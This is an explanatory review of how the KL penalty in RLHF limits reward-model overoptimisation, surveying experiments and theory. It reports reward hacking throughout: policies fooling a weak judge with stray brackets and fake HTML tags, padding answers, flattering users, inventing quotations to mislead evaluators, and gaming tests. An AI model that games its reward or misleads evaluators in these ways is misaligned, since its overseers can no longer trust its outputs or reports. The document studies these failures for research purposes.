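Gao and colleagues fitted their formula for reinforcement learning to runs with no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, they varied the strength of the penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised one but the same gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

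A strong penalty also made the divergence level off, whereas without a penalty it kept growing. The gold score therefore stopped changing at a point on the same curve, which a developer could have reached by training without a penalty and stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues describe the penalty's effect on the gold score as akin to early stopping for this reason, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

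In an idealised case, stopping training early gives exactly the same policy as imposing a penalty. Suppose each training step multiplies every response's probability by $\exp(\eta r)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. After $k$ steps without any penalty, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(k\eta r)$, which is the optimum of the penalised objective with β equal to $1/(k\eta)$. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a policy trained with a step size of 0.1 would reach the β = 1 optimum after 10 steps and the β = 0.5 optimum, where the faulty response C dominates, after 20.

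PPO on a neural network does not follow this path exactly, which may explain the difference in proxy scores. No policy with the same or lower divergence has a higher proxy reward than the penalised optimum, because such a policy would also score higher on the penalised objective. A penalty therefore favours policies that gain more proxy reward for the same divergence. In this experiment, that gain in proxy reward did not increase the gold reward.

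Readers have disputed what the comparison with early stopping shows. The evidence for equivalence is that the gold curves overlap, but the proxy scores differ, so the two procedures produce different policies that the gold model happens to rate equally. If the proxy were almost as good as the gold model, a higher proxy score at the same divergence would have to bring a higher gold score too. By this argument, the equivalence should disappear as reward models improve.

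The opposing explanation is that a penalised run takes many more steps to reach a given divergence, and the policy uses those steps to find more errors in the proxy. The additional proxy reward would then be spurious, and a better reward model would remove it without raising the gold score. Deciding between these explanations would require repeating the experiment with proxies of increasing quality. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty with only one size of proxy.

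They also warn that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. They mostly used PPO's default settings, and PPO's clip, which limits each update, already slowed the drift from the initial policy. This indirect slowing seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did, and they say they do not know why.

Even if the equivalence holds, a penalty is more convenient than early stopping. Both choosing β well and stopping at the right moment require a developer to evaluate the policy repeatedly with something better than the proxy. But with a penalty, a run that has settled at an acceptable distance will not get much worse if training continues.

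### A small penalty with several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran a similar experiment with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies in the main experiments had 44 million. Human labellers often disagree, so in some experiments the researchers reversed a random 25% of the gold model's labels before training the proxies on them. Each PPO run lasted 3,000 steps.

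With a single proxy and the noisy labels, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation but considerably lowered the final gold score. The final gold score was highest with a much smaller coefficient, 0.01, which was too weak to fully prevent the gold score from declining.

The researchers mainly proposed using an ensemble of five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They tested two cautious ways of combining the scores. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest of the five. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus a coefficient times the variance.

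Suppose that in the earlier example four of the proxies score the faulty response C at 5 and the fifth scores it at −1, while all five score A at 1 and B at 2. The average for C is 3.8, so a policy trained on the average would still favour it. Taking the worst case gives C a score of −1, and uncertainty weighting with a coefficient of 0.5 gives it 0.92, just below A's score. B would have the highest score under either method.

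Without a KL penalty, both ensemble methods reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. Without the ensemble, the penalty had to be twenty times stronger, which reduced performance.

A likely reason is that the ensemble and the anchor deal with different errors. The ensemble exposes the problem with C when the five proxies disagree about it. But proxies that share a pretrained model and a dataset will sometimes make the same mistake, and if all five score C at 5, only the penalty for moving away from the anchor discourages the policy from producing it.

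Coste and colleagues offer good evidence that a small penalty helps when combined with other safeguards. Their results are less encouraging about using it alone against overoptimisation, as in InstructGPT.

### Direct comparisons with and without the penalty

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report some of the clearest results for the penalty, although they set out to replace it. Their alternative, gradient regularisation, penalises the size of the gradient during training, which steers the policy towards parameter settings where small changes barely alter the reward. They reason that a narrow peak in the proxy reward is often an error, while a broad plateau is more likely to reflect real quality.

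The first set of experiments used AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, supplied the preferences for training the reward models and judged how often the trained policy's answers beat reference answers. The second set used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers. Its rewards came from either a rule that checked the answer or a language model acting as judge. The policies were Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

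The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and test accuracy for GSM8K.

| Task and source of reward | Policy size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
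| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, rule-based | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

On AlpacaFarm the penalty helped at every size. Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping in every run, choosing when to stop by the win rate during training. If the penalty's only effect were to stop the policy at a good point, it should have added little.

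The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because the unpenalised runs had no setting like β to tune. The researchers tried five values of β for each of the two smaller models and two for the largest, and reported the best result. Chance variation between runs could therefore account for some of the advantage, though probably not for a gap of 8.6 percentage points at 3 billion parameters.

The most dramatic result came from the judge experiment, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the problem and the correct solution to score the correctness of the policy's answer from 1 to 5. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with it. The researchers saw unpenalised policies get undeservedly high scores by using surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. In the 0.5-billion-parameter run that they plotted, the judge's scores rose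 sharply while true accuracy peaked early.

For the smaller policy, the penalty's advantage with a judge was only 3.5 points. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the standard deviation across three runs was 3.8 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it. Gradient regularisation reached 41.0%, much better than training with or without the penalty.

When a rule checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference to the larger one. A rule that compares a number with the right answer is much harder to exploit than a weak judge, so the penalty held the policy back with little benefit. The policy could still gain reward easily through formatting, which earned up to 3 points, while a correct answer earned 2. The researchers found that the 0.5-billion-parameter policy focused too much on formatting without the penalty, but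 adding the penalty did not improve its accuracy.

Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β in the GSM8K experiments but carried over a conservative value from their work with reward models. A weaker penalty might have reduced the smaller policy's performance less. Their code puts the penalty in the loss, using the TRL library's standard estimate, so its gradients may have the errors that Tang and Munos identified. The experiments therefore test the penalty as many developers implement it, which may differ from the penalty in the usual formula.

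Gradient regularisation beat the penalty in all seven comparisons without holding the policy near its starting point. Its theoretical justification is less secure than these results, because the proofs assume continuous actions with normally distributed variation, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. The researchers also acknowledge that the method might encourage reward hacking if the reward model has a broad plateau of wrong answers, though they did not see this happen.

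### Distance from the reference and distance from the data

The penalty measures how far the policy drifts from the reference model, but the reward model's accuracy depends on the comparisons it was trained on. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to restrict the policy to the region those comparisons cover.

One method trains each reward model to also predict the next token in the responses of its own training data. If the reward model gives a token a probability below 1 in 10,000, the method treats the token as unsupported and assigns a very low value to continuing from there. A policy can then move far from the reference without any extra penalty, as long as it uses supported tokens.

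Their measurements suggest that unsupported tokens are a useful warning sign of reward-model errors. They collected responses from ordinary PPO runs and paired each one with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. When a response contained only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model about which answer was better 75.9% of the time. When it contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.1%. Two repeat runs gave gaps of 9 and 16 points. The share of responses with unsupported tokens grew during training.

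The experiment also compares PPO with and without a KL penalty, using the same proxies and gold model, so its design is a fair test of the penalty. The proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters, the gold model had 8 billion and the policy had 7 billion. Dai and colleagues show the results as training curves, without giving numbers. They report that most of the alternatives to their own method, which included the penalty and ensembles, still suffered from overoptimisation. When they varied the penalty's strength, the penalty ensured a steady rise in the gold score only near the initial policy, while their own method kept improving the score at larger divergences.

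The penalty limited one familiar exploit, which is to write longer responses. Ordinary PPO produced responses close to the maximum length the program allowed, while the penalised policy wrote shorter ones.

These results support the view that a penalty protects against reward-model errors near the reference model, but they are weaker evidence that the new method can replace the penalty, because the published algorithm keeps a KL term alongside the new restriction. The researchers say they ensured a fair comparison with the penalty-only version, but without figures a reader cannot work out how much each part contributed.

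Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers extends the range of answers that its comparisons cover. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is $b\,d \log k$ higher than with a single stage. On the illustrative curve above, the gold score peaked at 1.8, and covering the same distance in four stages would add about 2.5. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

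### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers measured the policy at different points in training. On the illustrative curve, an unpenalised run that continues to 148 nats ends with a gold score of zero, while a penalised run that settles at 20 nats ends with 1.8. The unpenalised run also scored 1.8 when it passed 20 nats, so a copy saved then would have been as good as the penalised model. Comparing only the finished models would therefore make the penalty seem essential when it was not.

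The GSM8K result with a model as judge compares finished models. It shows that a penalty can prevent a collapse in a run of fixed length, which helps developers who can't reliably detect one. But a policy may not need the penalty to reach 55.5%, because the unpenalised policy may have scored much higher earlier in training, before it began exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

Gao and colleagues instead tested whether the penalty raises the gold score attainable at a given distance. In their experiment, it did not. Coste and colleagues' results for a single proxy fit both findings. A penalty strong enough to prevent any decline in the gold score also held that score down, and a much weaker penalty gave the best result at the end of a 3,000-step run.

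The AlpacaFarm result is harder to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' result. The penalty raised the win rate by between 4 and 9 points, even though early stopping was available in every run. The difference may come from the training algorithms. Ackermann and colleagues made a single update from each batch of responses, so PPO-style clipping had no effect, while in Gao and colleagues' runs clipping was already restraining the policy. A penalty may help more when nothing else slows the policy's drift. Unpenalised policies may also pass their best point so quickly that periodic checks miss it. Neither group tested these explanations, and the two experiments also differed in their models, data and form of penalty.

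A penalty is therefore not always just a form of early stopping. The claim that the anchor gets the best possible result from a reward model is even weaker. Gradient regularisation got more out of the same reward models in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, and an ensemble allowed a far weaker penalty in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

The penalty's effect also depends on how easily the reward can be exploited. The penalty made the largest difference with a judge that was easy to fool, and it was neutral or harmful when a rule checked the answers. Ackermann and colleagues also found that gradient regularisation with a weak judge could match unregularised training with a stronger one. A better reward can therefore replace some of the restraint on the policy.

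### Gold models and judges as stand-ins for people

Using a gold model makes these experiments affordable, but it means treating one neural network's scores as the truth. On the riddle, the gold model gave the correct answer, "A sponge", a score of 0.48, and gave 0.55 to an answer claiming that a pothole lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The policy that gave the pothole answer therefore counted as improved, even though the answer was wrong.

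Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated. Their proxies and gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture. If a proxy and the gold model share a weakness, a policy that exploits it raises both scores, and the exploitation looks like an improvement. Gold scores can therefore understate exploitation, and they cannot show whether an anchor limits the exploitation of shared errors.

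Labels from a gold model are also unusually consistent. Coste and colleagues randomly reverse some of them, which brings the rate of disagreement closer to that of human labellers, but people's mistakes are often systematic. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The labellers' choices were wrong in that case, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have rewarded the trick. None of the gold-model experiments covers cases where what labellers choose differs from what they want.

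Using a large language model as a judge raises a similar problem. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for the AlpacaFarm reward models and decided the final win rates. If it is biased towards a certain style, the reward model learns to give that style higher scores, and the final evaluation counts it as quality. The win rates measure how well each method matched GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, which may differ from people's.

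Dai and colleagues ran a smaller test with a different judge, GPT-4o, and a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset. After 79 training steps, ordinary PPO beat the initial model in 50.8% of comparisons. After 158 steps it won only 46.8%, although the proxy reward had kept rising. The rise and fall therefore also occurs when the judge is not a gold model. The test did not include a version with only the KL penalty, so it does not show whether the penalty would have prevented the decline.

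These problems don't affect GSM8K because its final scores depend on an answer key, so the fall to 1.9% is a real loss of accuracy. But the result covers only one kind of task and a judge no larger than the policy, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy it appears to come from a single run of each method.

The policies in all of these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues caution that theirs were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for policies that are. Human judgements provide even less evidence. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers judged policies at many distances from the reference, but they never judged an unpenalised policy alongside a penalised one at the same distance.

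## Which reward-model flaws can be exploited without moving far?

The KL penalty depends on how improbable a change was under the reference model, not on whether it does harm, so some reward-model errors are much cheaper to exploit than others. Suppose that 10% of the SFT model's answers contain some habit, such as padding, and that training raises this to 50% while changing nothing else. The divergence is

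$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

Now suppose that training makes the policy produce one particular string of gibberish half the time. If the reference gave the string a probability of $e^{-100}$, which is what 25 tokens with a probability of about 1.8% each would come to, the divergence is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{e^{-100}} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{1} \approx 49 \text{ nats}$$

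Ziegler and colleagues limited some of their fiction policies to a KL divergence of 6 nats. That limit would allow eleven independent shifts like the padding one, but the string could appear in only about 6% of answers.

Under the formula for the optimal policy, a lead of $g$ points in reward multiplies the odds of a habit by $\exp(g/\beta)$. With β at 0.05, a lead of 0.11 points raises the habit from 10% to 50%, whereas the gibberish string needs a lead of 5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.11 means that labellers choose the answer with the habit 53% of the time, and a lead of 5 means that they choose the string 99% of the time. A slight bias in the comparisons can therefore make a habit much more common, while gibberish needs a very large scoring error, which is realistic mainly when the errors are heavy-tailed.

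SFT models already give padded, flattering or confident-sounding answers some of the time, so anchoring to one should limit these faults much less than it limits gibberish.

If a flaw grows during a run with a penalty, that shows only that the penalty was too weak to prevent it. Measuring how much the penalty restrained the flaw requires runs with different values of β.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made that comparison for answer length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack Exchange), and synthetic preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). Their standard PPO runs used a β of 0.04. They also tried 0.12, and found that larger values kept training from converging.

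| Preference data | Length of SFT answers (tokens) | Length at β = 0.04 | Length at β = 0.12 | Win rate of β = 0.12 against β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 45% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 250 | 45% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 43% |

Tripling β removed most of the extra length on WebGPT but had little effect on the other two datasets. On Stack Exchange, the answers were already close to the maximum length the program allowed, so the comparison is less informative there.

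The stronger penalty also made the answers worse, according to language models that simulated human judges. The SFT models won 42%, 42% and 37% of comparisons with the standard PPO models, and the stronger penalty removed more than half of PPO's improvement over SFT in every case. The simulated judges may favour longer answers, which could explain part of the loss on WebGPT but not the loss on RLCD, where the answers were no shorter.

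Singhal and colleagues also grouped answers by length to measure how much of the rise in reward came from better scores at the same length. Moving from the standard penalty to the stronger one raised this share from 2% to 15% on WebGPT and from 53% to 57% on Stack Exchange, but lowered it from 27% to 19% on RLCD. The stronger penalty made the total gain smaller, but length accounted for a similar share of it on Stack Exchange and a larger share on RLCD.

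The anchor helped in another of their experiments, which replaced the reward model with a score for how close an answer came to a target length. On RLCD, the policy trained with the penalty beat the SFT model in 64% of comparisons, while the policy trained without it did so in 51%, even though its answers were much longer. The differences on the other datasets were 3 points or less. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive text would have diverged further from the SFT model, so the penalty pushed the policy to reach the target length with description instead. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the calculation above, because the anchor would have discouraged improbable long answers without preventing long answers in general.

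In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) varied β between 0.0025 and 0.02 while training Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Larger values stopped answers from growing too long, but they also kept the policy closer to the SFT model and lowered its score with GPT-4 as judge. When the researchers also capped the reward for each answer, changing β made little difference near the SFT model's usual length.

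### Errors that several reward models share

The anchor could discourage response C in the earlier example because the reference almost never produced it. The anchor offers much less protection when all the reward models in an ensemble overrate something the reference often produces.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such errors. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they pretrained five models with different random seeds, then trained each on preferences. Ensembles of these models generally worked better than single reward models or ensembles built from one pretrained model, but policies still exploited errors that all five shared.

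On a helpful-assistant task, about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, with similar shares among preferred and rejected replies. After training against the ensemble with β at 0.05, roughly half of the policy's replies were lists. The SFT model was trained on the preferred replies, so it probably also wrote lists about 8% of the time. Moving from 8% to 50% requires a KL divergence of only 0.61 nats, a penalty of 0.03 points at this β.

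In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, rewarding good summaries of Reddit posts doubled the length of the summaries and led to longer copied passages. Rewarding factual consistency with a news article instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, presumably because fewer details leave less room for error. Eisenstein and colleagues report each of these changes at a single penalty weight, β, so how much the penalty reduced them cannot be determined from these results.

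Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way on inputs far from their training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a related theoretical result that an ensemble with a shared bias still converges, but to the policy that suits the biased average reward. Adding more reward models with the same bias does not remove it.

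### Persuasive wrong answers

A reward model can also learn errors from the people whose judgements it is trained to predict. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

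RLHF barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved of the models' output more often. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a task-specific reward model, and from 47% to 70% with one trained on general preferences. In programming, where the reward came from passing the two simplest tests, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

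In a question about a passage on free-to-read academic journals, the trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The SFT model also invented evidence for wrong answers, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On one programming problem, a trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The SFT model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

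These changes look like the kind that an anchor restrains only weakly, since the SFT model already argued for wrong answers. But Wen and colleagues do not report the KL divergence from the SFT model, so we don't know how far the policy moved. They also give no KL coefficient, saying only that they used PPO from the open-source TRLX library and followed common RLHF practices. Common practice includes a KL penalty, so they probably used one, but the experiment does not show whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

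When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers, correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed reward. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused most of the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Flattery

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In one test prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes".

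Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this more common. Suppose that the reference agrees with a false claim with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average over its corrections. The optimal policy's probability of agreeing then changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

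Flattery therefore increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When β is large, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. Doubling a large β halves the increase, but no finite value removes it.

The anchor gives good protection when $p(1-p)$ is small. This factor is 0.25 if the SFT model agrees half the time and about 0.01 if it agrees 1% of the time, so the same reward bias has about 25 times less effect on the model that rarely agrees.

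Shapira and colleagues also show that a stronger penalty can increase flattery. For example, suppose the reference agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, while the rest are excellent and score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, so with β at 5 the optimal policy agrees slightly more often than the reference, 51% of the time. With β at 1, the optimal policy mostly gives the excellent corrections and agrees only 15% of the time.

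The researchers tested how often reward models favour flattery. For each prompt, which contained a user's mistake or challenge, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers used different instructions to generate the two sets, so the scores may partly reflect differences in style, such as a more encouraging tone.

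The researchers then used best-of-$n$ sampling to test whether these differences predicted behaviour. Choosing from more answers increased flattery on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and reduced it on the others. Best-of-$n$ sampling stays close to the starting model, so the result supports the view that flattery can grow without much drift. A PPO-trained model also flattered more than the SFT model it came from, but the researchers compared only one finished model and did not vary its KL penalty.

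Other evidence suggests that the SFT model may be the larger source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy after each stage of training in open models including SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. Supervised fine-tuning generally caused the largest increase, while preference training added little or nothing. On one measure, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, added 7.2 percentage points for Tülu 3. If the SFT model is already sycophantic, a penalty for moving away from it helps to preserve that behaviour.

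These findings are consistent with the theory. Shapira and colleagues' reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so increases on some prompts could partly offset decreases on others.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes 40 GRPO runs, each emphasising or suppressing a particular value. After 1,000 steps, 19 of the 20 models trained to emphasise a value were more sycophantic than a neutral baseline's average, and all 20 trained to suppress one were less sycophantic. Most of the individual differences were small compared with their statistical uncertainty, but the overall pattern suggests that training can increase or decrease sycophancy depending on what it rewards. The experiment compared values, so it does not isolate the effect of an anchor.

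None of these experiments compares flattery at different values of β, so the claim that a KL penalty cannot remove flattery is supported mainly by theory.

### Raising β or correcting the reward

Developers could raise β until all of these shifts are small. In the opening example, a habit with a lead of 0.11 points rises from 10% of answers to 50% when β is 0.05, but only to 25% when β is 0.1 and 12% when β is 0.5. However, raising β limits the increase in a useful habit with the same starting rate and lead by exactly as much.

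Eisenstein and colleagues measured the cost by training at several values of β on the helpful-assistant task. A larger reward model, with 11 billion parameters, scored the results:

| β | One reward model, 220 million parameters | One reward model, 3 billion parameters | Ensemble of five separately pretrained models, 3 billion parameters each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 2.32 | 2.55 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 2.02 | 2.20 |
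| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

For the weakest reward model, raising β from 0.025 to 0.1 improved the result by 1.78 points. For the stronger single model, the same change lowered it by 0.73 points, and raising β to 0.3 lowered it by 1.56. At 0.3, the choice of reward model hardly mattered, because the policy learned little from any of them.

These figures may overstate the drop in quality from a larger β, because the model that scored the results had learned from the same preferences and may also have scored lists too highly. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as judge, they found more reward hacking at large divergences.

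Correcting the reward can avoid much of this trade-off. The ordinary reward model in *ODIN* identified the preferred answer 87% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 39% of the time when it was the shorter one. Chen and colleagues trained a version with two outputs, one that tracked length and one trained to be independent of it, and used only the second in reinforcement learning. This second output had an overall accuracy of 69.2%, less than 1 percentage point below the ordinary model's, and almost no correlation with length. At any given response length above about 210 tokens, policies trained on it scored higher with GPT-4 as judge than policies trained on the ordinary reward. Eight students also favoured the new method when they compared selected models whose responses were of similar length.

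In one example, the prompt was to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. The policy trained on the corrected reward replied in 18 tokens that the sum is 8. A policy trained on the ordinary reward with a direct length penalty used 69 tokens to make the same point and add that it was glad to have helped.

Changing the preference data can work too, though less reliably. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack Exchange comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and beat the standard PPO model in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length after balancing, and on WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy almost to chance.

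Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from increasing flattery. It subtracts $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward for agreeing with a false claim whenever that quantity is positive. If every agreeing answer scores 0.11 points higher than every answer that corrects the claim, the formula subtracts 0.11 points. The correction keeps flattery at the reference model's rate but does not reduce it below that, and the researchers have not yet tested it in training. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy might learn to exploit the detector's errors.

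All of these corrections require developers to know which flaw they are looking for. Because a KL penalty doesn't require this, there is good reason to keep one for unforeseen failures, even when it does little to reduce padding or flattery.

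## When can closeness to the reference be proved to protect the true goal?

Keeping a KL penalty as insurance against unforeseen errors makes sense only if a policy close to the reference cannot have a much lower true reward. For very small divergences, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality proves this, whatever errors the reward model makes. If every response's true reward lies between 0 and 1, moving from the reference to the policy changes the average true reward by at most

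$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference changes the expected reward by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, the full range of the reward, so the inequality gives no protection. Proving a guarantee at the 6 or 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed requires an assumption about the reward model's errors or about the reference.

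### A proxy that correlates with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, $r$, over the reference model's own responses. The two rewards may still differ by any amount on responses that the reference rarely produces. The paper's definition of reward hacking is narrower than most. A policy trained on such a proxy is hacking only if its true reward is lower than the reference's, so a policy that improves less than it could have does not count.

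Their main theorem measures both rewards in standard deviations over the reference's responses. If $\tilde g$ is the policy's gain in average proxy reward and $g$ its gain in average true reward, then

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\Big), \qquad \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

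The second formula defines the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved.

The proof splits the proxy into $r$ times the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$ over the reference's responses. The proxy can rise without the true reward rising only if the policy moves probability towards responses with a large remainder. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this raises the average remainder by at most the remainder's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Any proxy gain above that maximum must come from the true reward.

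In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had reference probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, proxy scores of 1, 2 and 5, and true rewards of 1, 2 and −3. The correlation is 0.70 even though the proxy is badly wrong about C, because C is so rare. For the policies that are optimal under a KL penalty, the theorem gives these results:

| Policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Lowest possible change in true reward, by the theorem | Actual change |
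|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.024 | +0.030 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.20 | 2.08 | −0.057 | −0.054 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 3.96 | 417 | −3.03 | −2.52 |

At β = 2, a developer who knew the correlation could be certain that the true reward had risen, without measuring it on the new policy.

The guarantee quickly becomes harder to obtain as the policy moves away from the reference. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, so at a KL of 6 nats it is at least 402. With a correlation of 0.7, the proxy reward would then have to rise by more than 14 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement, and even with a correlation of 0.95 it would have to rise by more than 6. The theorem can guarantee improvement for small changes to an SFT model, but probably not for the policies that RLHF usually produces.

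Developers also have to estimate $r$, for example from human ratings of the reference's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reward model's mean squared error on those responses is at most $ε$ times the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1-ε$.

Even when the correlation is high, the theorem may not guarantee an improvement. For every value of $r$ between 0 and 1, the researchers construct a case in which a better policy exists but the guaranteed gain never exceeds zero. In these cases, the proxy varies partly because of differences between starting situations, which the policy does not choose, just as a chatbot does not choose its prompts. Training on the guarantee would then leave the policy at the reference, so it would avoid reward hacking but learn nothing.

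### How chi-squared divergence treats rare responses

Both divergences average a quantity over the policy's responses. For a response that is $w$ times as common as under the reference, that quantity is $\log w$ in KL divergence and $w - 1$ in chi-squared divergence. At β = 0.5, C is 646 times as common, so the values are 6.5 and 645.

The difference changes which policy is best. Under a KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward. If the penalty is instead β times the chi-squared divergence, the optimum is

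$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big(1 + \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{2\beta}\Big)$$

where $r(y)$ is the proxy reward and $\bar r$ is its average under the reference. The formula holds as long as no probability comes out negative. In the example, lowering β to about 0.05 removes A, raises B to 96.1% and raises C to only 3.9%. The true reward is then 1.81, whereas no KL penalty allowed more than about 1.125.

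B stays more common than C because it starts out 99 times as common, and growth in proportion to reward is too slow to close that gap. If C had been as common as B under the reference, it would have overtaken B under either penalty. A chi-squared penalty therefore adds protection against rare exploits but not against common faults such as padding. Chi-squared preference optimisation, a relative of DPO, uses the same divergence.

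### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five environments where training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking:

- In a traffic simulator, the true goal was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. A policy trained on the proxy stopped a car on the on-ramp for good, so that traffic on the motorway could flow freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy set lockdown rules, and the proxy left out their political cost.
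- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the policy gave insulin, and the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes. The proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.
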